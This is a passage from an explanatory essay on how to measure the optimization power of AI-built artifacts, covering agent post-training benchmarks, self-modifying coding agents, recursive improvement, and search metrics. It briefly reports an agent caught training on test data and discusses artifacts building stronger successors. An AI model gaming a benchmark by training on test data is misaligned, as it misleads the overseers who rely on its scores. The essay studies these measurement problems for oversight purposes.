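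They also showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, which raised the average to 18.1%. The prompted models did better than the models Opus 4.6 trained on four of the seven benchmarks. Opus 4.6's lead in the weighted average came entirely from function calling, where its models scored 75.9% and the prompted ones 1.7%.

Some agents beat the official models on individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's instruction-tuned version scores 67%. This was one of the agent's best results. Across all four base models and repeated runs, the agent averaged only 30.8% on function calling, partly because the judge caught it training on test data in some runs.

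The comparison with Google is also uneven, with each side having an advantage. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, compared with the agent's ten. But Google was training one model to hold conversations, write code, work in many languages and behave safely, while the agent only had to do well on one test.

### Results since March

Agents have improved quickly on the original seven benchmarks and four base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%. The system in *TrainExplorer* (2026) reached 39.0%, closing 72% of the gap between the scores of the untrained and official models. It draws its training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one part of the training pipeline at a time to identify which changes help.

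A newer version of the benchmark, 1.2, leaves out function calling and scales up the six remaining weights so that they still add to one. This reweighting alone changes some scores a lot. Opus 4.6's result from March, for example, would fall from 23.2% to about 18.9%, slightly below the score of the prompted base models.

*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists version 1.2 results from early November for one base model, Qwen3-4B. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 53.7%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.8%. The official instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scores 61.2%.

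| Results | Base models | Benchmarks | Untrained | Best agent | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, March | Four | Seven | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November | Four | Seven | 7.5% | 39.0% | 51.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, November | Qwen3-4B only | Six | 15.5% | 53.7% | 61.2% |

The first two rows can be compared with each other, but not with the third. Qwen3-4B is the easiest of the four base models to get a high score with. When Rank and colleagues gave the untrained models worked examples, Qwen3-4B averaged 31.7% and Gemma-3-4B only 8.9%. The rise from 23.2% to 53.7% therefore reflects a stronger starting model and a different set of tests as well as better agents.

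Fable 5.1's models beat the official Qwen3-4B on three of the six tasks (writing, health advice and Python). They are still far behind in competition mathematics, scoring 25.3% against 53.3%. As before, the agent submitted a different specialized model for each test, while the official scores all come from one model.

### Why a high score need not mean a strong optimizer

A PostTrainBench score measures how well the artifact performs a named task, and the benchmark uses that score to grade the builder. The builder in the HumanEval run was clearly optimizing. When its training job timed out, it changed the plan and still raised the score, which is the kind of recovery from disturbance that Flint's definition requires. But the model it produced may not optimize anything. Like the bottle cap, a network trained to fill in the arguments of a function call can do its job without searching.

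The warehouse scheduler, program B, searches through thousands of schedules, but it would score zero on all seven benchmarks because it cannot read a question. A lookup table containing the answers would score 100% on the multiple-choice and arithmetic tests without searching. A rule that identified strong optimizers by these scores would allow B and ban the table.

A benchmark of scheduling problems would be a better test of B, but even a score on the right task has limits. One limit is that the score can't exceed 100%. An agent in the *TrainExplorer* comparison raised the function-calling score to 96.75%, so an agent twice as capable could raise it by at most 3.25 points more.

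The gain also depends on how much room for improvement the starting model leaves. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents a similar assignment with audio and video tasks and a 24-hour budget. Its agents include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do well on the text version. On these tasks, though, 52.1% of the 48 average results (one for each agent on each task) were below the starting model's score, and the largest average gain was 0.73 percentage points. The agents were no weaker as optimizers than on the text version, but their usual methods did not work here.

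A score on the target task also doesn't measure how training changed the model's other abilities. When the agents in *MMPostTrainBench* trained a model to repair software using images, its scores on two non-target tests changed too. Its score on a test of image understanding rose by 0.12 to 1.67 points, depending on the agent, and its score on an audio test fell by 0.20 to 1.00 points. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring agents to produce one model with the highest average over six benchmarks. Agents therefore can't submit a separate specialized model for each benchmark, but changes in abilities outside the six benchmarks would still go unnoticed.

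Finally, the score belongs to a model and its harness together, and the same model can score very differently in another harness.

### Does today's score predict tomorrow's?

Many artifacts can still change after the builder delivers them, because somebody may train them further or they may modify themselves. A limit on strong optimizers therefore has to cover what an artifact could become, but a benchmark measures only what it can do now.

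*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* examines this for the two usual stages of post-training. Developers often pick the model that scores best after supervised fine-tuning and then apply reinforcement learning to it. The paper gives extensive counterexamples in which the higher-scoring model did not end up better, and in some cases it ended up substantially worse than the lower-scoring one. Training on simple or very uniform examples can raise the score after fine-tuning without improving the result of reinforcement learning.

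Other measurements can predict much better. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) measures how much probability base models assign to the actions in coding work before they can do the coding tasks of interest. As in Qin and Zhang's experiments, the probabilities can reveal differences that don't show up in success rates.

The measure ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as the SWE-bench Verified scores they got after their developers post-trained them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, was 0.915 for one version of the measure and 0.964 for another. Ten models is a small sample, and professional developers built all of them, so the result is weak evidence about a model that an AI trains narrowly to pass one test.

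### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The difference between present score and future potential matters most when the artifact is also a builder. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) studies coding agents that edit their own code. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent rewrites the harness around a fixed language model.

The search grows a tree of agents from an initial agent at the root. At each step, it either has an agent in the tree make a modified copy of itself, which becomes that agent's child, or tests an agent on one more coding task. When the budget runs out, the search returns the agent estimated to be best.

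Earlier systems favoured agents with high benchmark scores when deciding which to modify next. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always picks the top scorer. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) picks at random, with odds that depend on each agent's score and the number of children it already has. Both assume that the agents best at coding will have the best descendants. Wang and colleagues suspected that a high scorer's descendants might fail to improve, while a mediocre agent's might keep improving.

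They call an agent together with all its descendants a *clade*, a term that the biologist Julian Huxley used for lineages with a common ancestor. An agent's **clade-metaproductivity**, or CMP, is the score they expect from the best member of its clade at the end of the search:

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in C(T_B, a) ]

Here a is the agent, T is the tree so far, and T_B is the tree when the budget B has run out. C(T_B, a) is the clade of a in that final tree, and U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. E stands for the expected value, because the search could unfold in many ways. (This form applies if the search picks its final agent by U. If it uses another score to pick, the U of the agent it picks replaces the maximum.)

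An agent's CMP depends not only on the agent but also on the remaining budget and how the search uses it, since an agent that the search never modifies has no descendants. An agent belongs to its own clade, so its CMP can't be lower than its own U. A very capable agent therefore has a high CMP even if it never produces a better child.

### Why CMP would be enough, given some assumptions

The "Gödel" in the name refers to the Gödel machine, proposed in 2003 by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a coauthor of the paper. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are impractical for real software. Wang and colleagues showed that, in their setting, someone who knew every agent's exact CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine without the proofs.

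Their argument is about a machine that holds one parent agent and one child. At each step it either accepts the child as the new parent or keeps the old one, and then produces another child. When the budget runs out, it must return one of the two agents. It can never go back to an agent further up the tree. The value of choosing an agent therefore depends only on what the machine will eventually get from that agent's clade, which is what CMP measures. The machine acts optimally by keeping whichever agent has the higher CMP.

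The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Only the final agent's utility matters, and nothing that happens earlier earns any reward.
2. Utility is performance on test tasks that the evaluator can reset, so earlier tests do not affect later ones.
3. The Gödel machine's proofs use none of the budget.
4. Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The first two assumptions hold reasonably well for coding benchmarks, but they would often fail for an agent doing real work. Agent C writes to haulage companies, and once a company has agreed to a new price, nobody can rerun the negotiation from the same starting point. The first assumption also means that CMP doesn't count any damage an agent causes while improving itself.

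### Estimating CMP

Nobody knows the exact CMP of an agent, because it depends on descendants that do not exist yet. Wang and colleagues estimate it by adding up all the tests that members of the clade have taken so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent P passed 5 of its 10 tests and its descendants passed 30 of 40. P's estimate pools these results, giving 35/50, or 70%. Agent Q passed 7 of 10 and its descendants passed 12 of 40, so its estimate is 19/50, or 38%. SICA would select Q because Q's own score is higher, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) would usually select P because P's estimate is higher.

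The estimate is an average, whereas CMP is about the clade's *best* member. To narrow this difference, HGM gives more tests to agents that have done well, so they count for more in the average. To choose which agent to modify, HGM draws a random number for each one from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate. The distribution is wide if the agent's clade has taken few tests and narrow if it has taken many. HGM then modifies the agent with the highest number. This method, called Thompson sampling, sometimes picks an agent from a little-tested clade even when another agent has a higher estimate.

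HGM adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the tree. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. SICA and DGM test each new agent as soon as they create it, and keep testing it even if it fails nine tasks in a row while an older agent looks more promising.

### How well the scores predict a lineage

After each search finished, Wang and colleagues found the best score among the descendants of every agent in the tree, excluding the agent itself. They then calculated the correlation between this score and the number the search had used to guide its choices. For SICA and DGM, that number was the agent's own benchmark score. For HGM, it was the clade estimate. They removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant from this estimate, because it would otherwise have included some of the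 results it was being compared with.

They did this on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several programming languages. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| Search and its guide | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | Polyglot, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
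| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| DGM, own score | 0.285 | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.357 |
| HGM, clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.873 |

In the weighted results, the agents' own scores correlated with their descendants' later success at between 0.27 and 0.44. The clade estimate correlated with it at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so the agents' own scores accounted for 7% to 20% of the variation in success between lineages, and the clade estimate accounted for 39% to 61%.

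The advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. Without the weighting, HGM's correlation on SWE-bench Verified drops to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. Each method also grew its own tree, so the table compares different predictors on different sets of agents. A fairer comparison would use both predictors on the same tree.

The clade estimate also draws on many more tests than a single agent has taken, which makes it less noisy. Wang and colleagues count this as one of its strengths, but it means that some of the improvement may come from having more data, not from any special connection to an agent's ability to improve itself. Relatives also share code. If a parent acquires a better tool for editing files, all its children may inherit it and score well, even if none of them is better at inventing new tools.

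A more basic drawback is that a newly delivered agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is just its own score. To learn more, the evaluator has to let the agent build successors and test those too. If the rule is meant to prevent strong successors, this test may produce what it forbids, so it would have to run in a secure environment.

### What HGM's agents could do elsewhere

All three searches started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the SWE-bench Verified subset and 20.3% of Polyglot. After at most 800 tests, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% and 30.5%, DGM's solved 53.3% and 27.1%, and SICA's solved 50.0% and 25.4%. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench Verified and stopped improving after 360 tests. The subset has only 60 tasks, so HGM's lead over DGM there was two tasks, but HGM used less than half the processor time (517 hours, compared with 1,231).

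Wang and colleagues then ran HGM on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests and a stronger initial agent. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent may have adapted to those tasks over thousands of tests, so they also tried it on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, after removing the 93 that also appear in SWE-bench Verified.

The final agent solved 40.1% of the 207 remaining tasks, and its original ancestor solved 34.8%. The improvement was 8.2 points on the familiar tasks and 5.3 points on these new ones, so most of it carried over. SWE-agent, a leading harness designed by people, used the same language model, GPT-5-mini, and solved 39.6%, one task fewer than HGM's agent.

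The improvements also carried over to a different language model. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, without changing the agent's code further. On all 300 tasks, the agent solved 57%, against 56.7% for the best human-designed agent on the official leaderboard. On the 207 unseen tasks, it was behind, at 47.8% against 48.3%. Each difference is a single task. These results are good evidence that the usefulness of the builder's changes did not depend on one model or one set of questions.

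However, these transfer tests measured coding. They did not measure whether the final agent was better than its ancestor at producing improved agents, the ability CMP is supposed to capture.

### Do the gains compound?

If gains compound, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier, a small breach of a limit could soon become a large one, because the artifact would build a stronger successor, which would build an even stronger one.

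A rising score is not enough to show that an agent is getting better at modifying itself. Suppose that ability never improves, and each new version is as likely to be worse as better. If the search keeps the best version so far, the best score will still go up over time, just as the best of a million random schedules beats the best of a thousand. HGM's climb from 40% to 56.7% could therefore have happened with or without compounding.

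A measure called *improvement@k* tests the improver directly. An evaluator gives it a standard agent a₀, allows it to make k modified versions, and subtracts the starting score from the best result:

improvement@k = max(U(a₁), …, U(a_k)) − U(a₀)

The evaluator then repeats the test with a different improver, using the same starting agent and the same k. Suppose an early version of agent C raises a standard scheduling agent's score from 40% to 46% in 20 attempts, and a later version raises it from 40% to 55% in the same number. The later version gains 15 points and the early one 6, so C has become a better improver. Both versions have to start from the same agent, because a version that started from itself, with a score of 80%, would have less room to improve.

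This distinction is especially useful for the Hyperagents framework. Zheng and colleagues explain that its agents can also edit the mechanism that generates their improvements. A change to that mechanism might leave the current coding score unchanged and still raise every later one.

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment comes close to such a test. They wanted to make a language model, GLM-5.3, better at training other models. They collected 350 complete records of agents running training experiments, keeping only those in which the trained model had closed more than half the gap to the official version. They then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on these records and had it train Qwen3-4B under PostTrainBench's usual limits.

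Before this fine-tuning, the models that GLM-5.3 trained had scored 36.6% overall. Afterwards they scored 45.6%. The records also contained poor decisions, such as badly chosen data. When Zheng and colleagues left the passages containing those decisions out of the training signal, the score rose further, to 48.2%. The harness, the base model and the ten-hour budget were the same throughout, so GLM-5.3 really had become a better builder. (The HumanEval part of the result deserves less trust, because the training records included material related to that test.)

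This result shows one step of improvement. People designed the dataset and ran the fine-tuning, and the improved GLM-5.3 then trained Qwen3-4B rather than its own successor. To show compounding, the improved GLM-5.3 would have to train another copy of GLM-5.3 to be a better trainer, and achieve a larger gain than the original GLM-5.3 could have from the same starting point.

A score taken at a single deadline doesn't show whether the builder has stalled or is still improving, and progress within a run often stops early. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five of its ten hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max improved until the end. On competition mathematics, the *TrainExplorer* system's best score so far rose from 13.3% at five hours to 33.3% at ten, while Claude Code made no further gains. That test has only 30 problems, and keeping the best of many attempts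 partly rewards luck, but the difference is large.

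## How can an artifact's search power be measured?

Search power is the quality of the solution a system finds within a given budget of trials, time or computation. It is easiest to measure when the artifact is an explicit search algorithm like program B, because an evaluator can count the schedules it tries and record the best score so far. Plotting that score against the number of trials gives a *convergence curve*.

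### Budgets, targets and crossing curves

Suppose a builder delivers two schedulers, Fast and Deep. The table shows the hours of overtime in the best schedule each has found for the same difficult day.

| Schedules tried | Fast | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 10 |

A *fixed-budget* comparison stops both programs after the same number of trials. Fast is ahead by 13 hours of overtime after 1,000 trials, and Deep is ahead by 9 hours after 100,000. A *fixed-target* comparison picks an amount of overtime and counts the trials each program needs to reach it. Fast reaches 22 hours after 1,000 trials. If Deep takes 5,000, Fast is five times faster for that target. For a target of 16 hours, Deep needs 10,000 trials, while Fast still hasn't reached it after 100,000, so Deep is at least ten times faster. Because the curves cross, which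 program is the stronger optimizer depends on the budget or target chosen.

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes how one benchmarking platform scores optimizers, recommends fixed targets, meaning that the evaluator measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a set level of performance rather than how well it performs within a set budget. "Five times faster" has a clear meaning on any problem, while "half as much overtime" is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to halve the overtime. Fixed targets also suit a limit on artifacts, since the evaluator can set the target at a worrying level of performance and measure how little computation the artifact needs to reach it. But a warehouse manager with ten minutes to plan the day would care more about the fixed-budget result.

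Hansen and colleagues count trials rather than seconds because seconds depend on the machine, the programming language and the quality of the code. This works for program B but not for agent C, which might reason for an hour and then propose a single excellent schedule. Counting only trials would make C's search power look enormous, so the evaluator has to count C's computation as well.

Many solvers make random choices, so the number of trials varies from run to run and some runs never reach the target. If a solver succeeds with probability s and restarts after each failure, then

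expected runtime = average successful run + ((1 − s)/s) × average failed run

For example, suppose a solver succeeds in half its runs, after 2,000 trials, and gives up after 10,000 trials in the other half. Its expected runtime is 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 trials, so a solver that always succeeds after 8,000 trials is faster. But if the unreliable solver gave up after 3,000 trials instead, its expected runtime would be 5,000 trials and it would be the faster one. Hansen and colleagues note that the rule for giving up can strongly affect the score.

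Evaluators can avoid relying on one target by using many. They record when each run first reaches each target, then plot the share of targets reached within each budget. The *area over the convergence curve* (AOCC) summarizes this plot in one number between 0 and 1:

AOCC = (1/B) × Σ (1 − (yᵢ − l)/(u − l)), summed over trials i = 1 to B

Here B is the budget and yᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of the smallest error so far, where the error is the distance from the true minimum. Values of yᵢ below l count as l, and values above u count as u. Van Stein and Bäck's *LLaMEA* (2024) uses AOCC to score optimizers written by AI, with l = −8 and u = 2, so a trial adds nothing while the error is 100 or more and adds the full amount once it is 10⁻⁸ or less.

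AOCC combines speed and final quality into one score, so it can't separate them. A solver that makes no progress for half the run and then finds the minimum scores 0.5, and so does one that reaches an error of 0.001 immediately and never improves. Someone worried about what an artifact can eventually achieve would need the whole curve to tell these two apart. AOCC also depends on the budget B. Fast would beat Deep with a budget of 1,000 trials but lose with 100,000, because at least 90% of the larger budget would come after the curves cross.

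### How AI-written optimizers score

LLaMEA has a language model write a complete optimizer in Python and then improve it. A test program runs each version on BBOB, a standard set of 24 mathematical functions with known minima. The optimizer can query a function's value at any point but has no access to the formula. In the main experiment, the points had five coordinates and each run allowed 10,000 queries. After each test, the language model received the average AOCC (area over the convergence curve) and an instruction to refine or redesign the algorithm. This cycle repeated 100 times.

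The best result was an algorithm that the model named "ERADS_QuantumFluxUltraRefined". It has nothing to do with quantum physics, and van Stein and Bäck found that it closely resembles differential evolution, a well-known method that improves a population of candidate points by combining them. In a final test on five-coordinate problems, the scores were:

| Optimizer | Score |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES, tuned for this test | 0.742 |
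| ERADS (AI-written) | 0.733 |
| CMA-ES, default settings | 0.703 |
| Differential evolution | 0.628 |

CMA-ES is one of the strongest human-designed general-purpose optimizers. ERADS, the AI-written program, beat the default version of CMA-ES. It had a lower average score over the whole run than a version tuned with the settings that won an earlier comparison of more than 52,000 variants, but it was ahead of that version after 10,000 trials. Here too, the result depends on whether the score covers the whole run or only the end.

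The curves also crossed on problems with 10 and 20 coordinates. Two other AI-written algorithms led even the tuned CMA-ES for the first 2,000 trials, but by about 10,000 trials the default CMA-ES was clearly ahead of all the others. Anyone who stopped the test at 2,000 trials would have picked the wrong algorithm for long runs.

Later systems kept the same basic method. *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026) describes LLaMEA-HPO, which uses a separate tuning program to choose numerical settings, and LLaMEA-BO, which writes Bayesian optimizers. These optimizers build a statistical model of the problem to get good results from few trials. In *LLaMEA-SAGE*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2026) added a model that learns which features of the code, such as the number of branches, are associated with high AOCC. The system then prompts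 the language model to increase or decrease one of those features.

The best LLaMEA-SAGE algorithm was tested on 50 new functions made by blending those in BBOB. It beat the winner of a 2025 competition on problems with 10 and 20 coordinates but lost on problems with five, the size that winner was tuned for. LLaMEA-SAGE also did better than plain LLaMEA on average, but with only five runs of each, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

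#### When a bug looks like search power

Many classic test functions have their minimum at or near the centre of the search area, so an optimizer that tends to try the centre will do well on them without searching well. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026) describes an AI-written program that created rows of zeros for some of its candidate points and never filled them in, which placed those candidates exactly at the centre. Its AOCC was 0.796 on functions with central minima and 0.434 when the minima were moved. With the bug fixed, it scored 0.442 and 0.441, so the bug accounted for nearly half of the original score on functions with central minima.

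To find out how common this is, Xu and colleagues screened 329 published AI-written optimizers. They moved each function's minimum by 10% of the search range and flagged an optimizer if its error typically grew more than tenfold. On problems with five coordinates, they flagged 6 of the 312 AI-written optimizers given the standard test (1.9%) and 149 of 325 human-designed ones (45.8%).

The AI-written programs may have done so well because most of them came from searches on benchmark functions whose minima are away from the centre. Xu and colleagues tested this by running LLaMEA 20 times on functions with central minima and 20 times on functions with randomly moved minima. On problems with ten coordinates, the test flagged five of the final programs from the first group and none from the second. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.094 after correction for testing twice).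 Moving the minimum before every run is an easy precaution for an evaluator.

### Active information

AOCC has no natural unit, and it requires a known minimum. *Active information*, a measure developed by William Dembski and Robert Marks, compares a search directly with blind sampling:

active information = log₂(q/p)

Here q is the probability that the search reaches a chosen target and p is the probability that blind sampling does. If the search always succeeds, this measure equals Yudkowsky's score for reaching the target.

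Suppose one schedule in 2²⁰, about a million, meets the target, and a solver that may submit one schedule succeeds a quarter of the time. Its active information is log₂(2⁻²/2⁻²⁰) = 18 bits. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) describes a better search as equivalent to blind sampling from a smaller space. Here the solver does as well as a random draw from four schedules, one of which meets the target.

The solver and the blind search get the same budget, so a solver that needs 1,024 trials to succeed a quarter of the time has only 8 bits of active information, because 1,024 blind draws have about a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of success. With an unlimited budget, both would always succeed and the active information would be zero. A low value can therefore mean that the solver is weak or that the target is easy to hit with that budget.

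An evaluator also has to estimate q, which is much easier than estimating a tiny p because the artifact succeeds often enough for the evaluator to count its successes. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) develops ways to estimate active information from repeated, independent runs.

#### No free lunch

No search method has high active information on every possible problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in their 1997 *no-free-lunch theorem*. They showed that any two search algorithms that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well on average across all the ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, if each assignment is equally likely. This is true even if one algorithm is a tree search and the other guesses blindly.

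Suppose, for example, that there are three schedules, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible assignments. If the first schedule turns out to be good, the second is good in two of the four remaining assignments and bad in the other two, so trying the first has taught the searcher nothing about the second. The same holds for any number of schedules, so no clever order of trials can help.

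In real warehouses, by contrast, similar schedules usually produce similar amounts of overtime, so Program B can learn from one schedule which others are worth trying. Its search power therefore depends on the class of problems it is applied to, and a score is incomplete unless it specifies that class.

#### Does a good search have to be expensive to find?

Dembski and Marks extended this reasoning from solutions to search methods. In their 2010 paper *The Search for a Search*, they argued that finding a search with a given amount of active information is at least as hard as solving the original problem.

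The core of the argument takes two lines. Suppose somebody picks a search strategy at random from all possible strategies, and that the average success rate of those strategies is p, the same as blind sampling. If a fraction g of them succeed with probability q or more, the average must be at least g × q. So g × q ≤ p, which means

g ≤ p/q = 2^(−b), where b = log₂(q/p)

At most one strategy in 2ᵇ can provide b bits of active information, so at most one in 262,144 would do as well as the 18-bit solver. *The Famine of Forte* proves a result of this form and shows that problems that strongly favour a particular algorithm are just as rare.

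If this applied to real builders, an evaluator could measure an artifact's active information and conclude that its builder had either done at least that much searching or started with equivalent knowledge.

Critics reply that the result depends on treating all problems, or all searches, as equally likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström raised this objection in 2007 against Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that evolution needs a designer. Under a uniform distribution, changing one letter of a genome would be as damaging as replacing the whole genome at random, which isn't true of living things. *The Famine of Forte* also limits its conclusion to someone who knows nothing about the field. A builder that has read a textbook doesn't pick strategies at random, and might write a tree search on its first attempt.

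The critics are right about how much work it takes to find a search, so active information is a poor measure of how hard the builder worked. It is still a good measure of the artifact, since calculating log₂(q/p) requires only the two success rates. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) objects instead to the word "information". Dembski's earlier measure assigns a lot of information to highly ordered, improbable outcomes, but they have little in standard algorithmic information theory, because a short program can describe them.

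### A speedup compared with what?

Blind sampling is a very weak baseline. Developers usually want to know whether a new optimizer beats the one they already use, and research on training language models shows that this comparison can easily mislead.

The training algorithm, or optimizer, adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years. Papers have proposed many replacements, typically reporting that they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims by comparing AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using different amounts of training text. It calculated speedup, a fixed-target measure, by dividing the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a certain loss by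 the amount the new optimizer needed.

Every optimizer has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. In a recipe that several earlier papers had used as their baseline, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW about twice as fast at training a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore have seemed twice as fast as AdamW when compared against that recipe, without being any better.

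Against the tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. The advantage shrank as the models grew, and the best alternatives, including Muon, were about 1.1 times as fast on the 1.2-billion-parameter model. The curves crossed here as well, because some optimizers reduced the loss quickly at first and then levelled off. A comparison halfway through training could therefore give the reverse of the final ranking.

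In a later paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute how much of the shrinkage is unavoidable. They argue that the settings need to change with model size in ways that differ between optimizers. With suitable scaling rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong rules. They also point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation, so slightly poor settings can create or hide a large speedup.

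*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents another remedy, which is to hold the overall size of each weight matrix constant and control only how far its direction changes at each step. This raised Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and the advantage grew with longer training.

The result also depends on the conditions and on when it is measured. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) finds that Muon holds up better than AdamW when each adjustment uses a larger batch of text. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares models after further training on specific tasks. The models trained with AdamW did better when the initial training used enough text, so the optimizer that reaches a target loss first does not always produce the more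 useful model.

AI-written solvers raise the same difficulty. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents an expert-written program for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. The agents improved the program on one set of problems. Lv and colleagues then tested the resulting programs on 21 larger problems of up to 47,608 cities, allowing an hour per run.

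| Program | Average excess over the best known tour |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.241% |
| Original, with one setting changed | 0.014315% |
| Best agent's version (Kimi K3) | 0.014367% |
| Worst agent's version (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.073% |

All four agents greatly outperformed the original program, but the original did at least as well as any of them when one setting, the number of candidate tours in its population, was cut from 300 to 100. On the smaller problems used for development, all four agents had beaten this adjusted version, and GPT-6 Astra had come first.

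The choice of measure affects the ranking even on the larger problems. The version written by GLM-5.3 matched the best known tour in 8 of its 210 runs, while the adjusted original did so once. Someone who needed the best possible tour and could run the program many times might prefer the GLM-5.3 version, although its average excess was more than three times as large.

The agents sometimes did more than rediscover a setting. On a factory scheduling problem, their versions reduced the average excess over the best known results from 2.05% to between 0.45% and 1.08%, on instances larger than any they had seen. Still, a builder's claim to have doubled an optimizer's speed is hard to interpret until someone has spent similar effort tuning the old one.

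### Search hidden in a trained network

All these measurements treat the artifact as a program whose trials an evaluator can count. But a trained network may search inside its weights, where the evaluator can't see any trials. Researchers have looked for this kind of search in networks that play chess and Sokoban.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. The network can also choose a move in a single pass, without the tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network considers future moves in that single pass or instead relies on rules of thumb, such as moving a threatened piece.

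The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to test the role of one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles with a single best line of play and used three tests:

1. *Activation patching.* They replaced the values for one square with values from a slightly different position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. Squares involved in later moves of the best line had unusually large effects.
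2. *Attention heads.* These are the parts of the network that move information between squares. Some of them carried information from the squares of future moves back to the squares of earlier ones. Disabling a head shows whether the network depends on it.
3. *A probe.* They trained a simple model to read the network's internal values and predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time.

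A probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. The patching experiments are stronger evidence because they show that changing the information changes the move. But they used puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, so they show that the network can look ahead, not how often it does.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes several lines of play. The look-ahead distance depends strongly on the position.

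Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the right move emerges partway through the network but is not the final choice. It repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues and concludes that the look-ahead still works but learned preferences override it. An evaluator who found the look-ahead might overestimate how well the network plays. Watching only its play, however, might miss an ability that further training could bring out.

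The evidence from Sokoban is in some ways more direct. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can make the level unsolvable with one bad push, so planning matters. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at every step, to play Sokoban. They built no planning algorithm into it, yet it solved more levels when they gave it extra computation steps before its first move.

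In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network of this kind sometimes walks in circles before a difficult stretch, which gives it more time to compute. They could predict its later moves from its memory and change those moves by editing the memory. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues identified plans inside such a network and found that it began to form them at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computing steps.

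This research took experts months on small networks that played games with clear rules. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model that schedules a warehouse, where it isn't obvious what would correspond to a square in a game.

### Performance against extra computation

The Sokoban result suggests a test that doesn't require looking inside the artifact. Give it more computation when it runs, known as *test-time computation*, and see how much better it does. If S(c) is its score with an amount of computation c, then

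slope = (S(c₂) − S(c₁)) / log₂(c₂/c₁)

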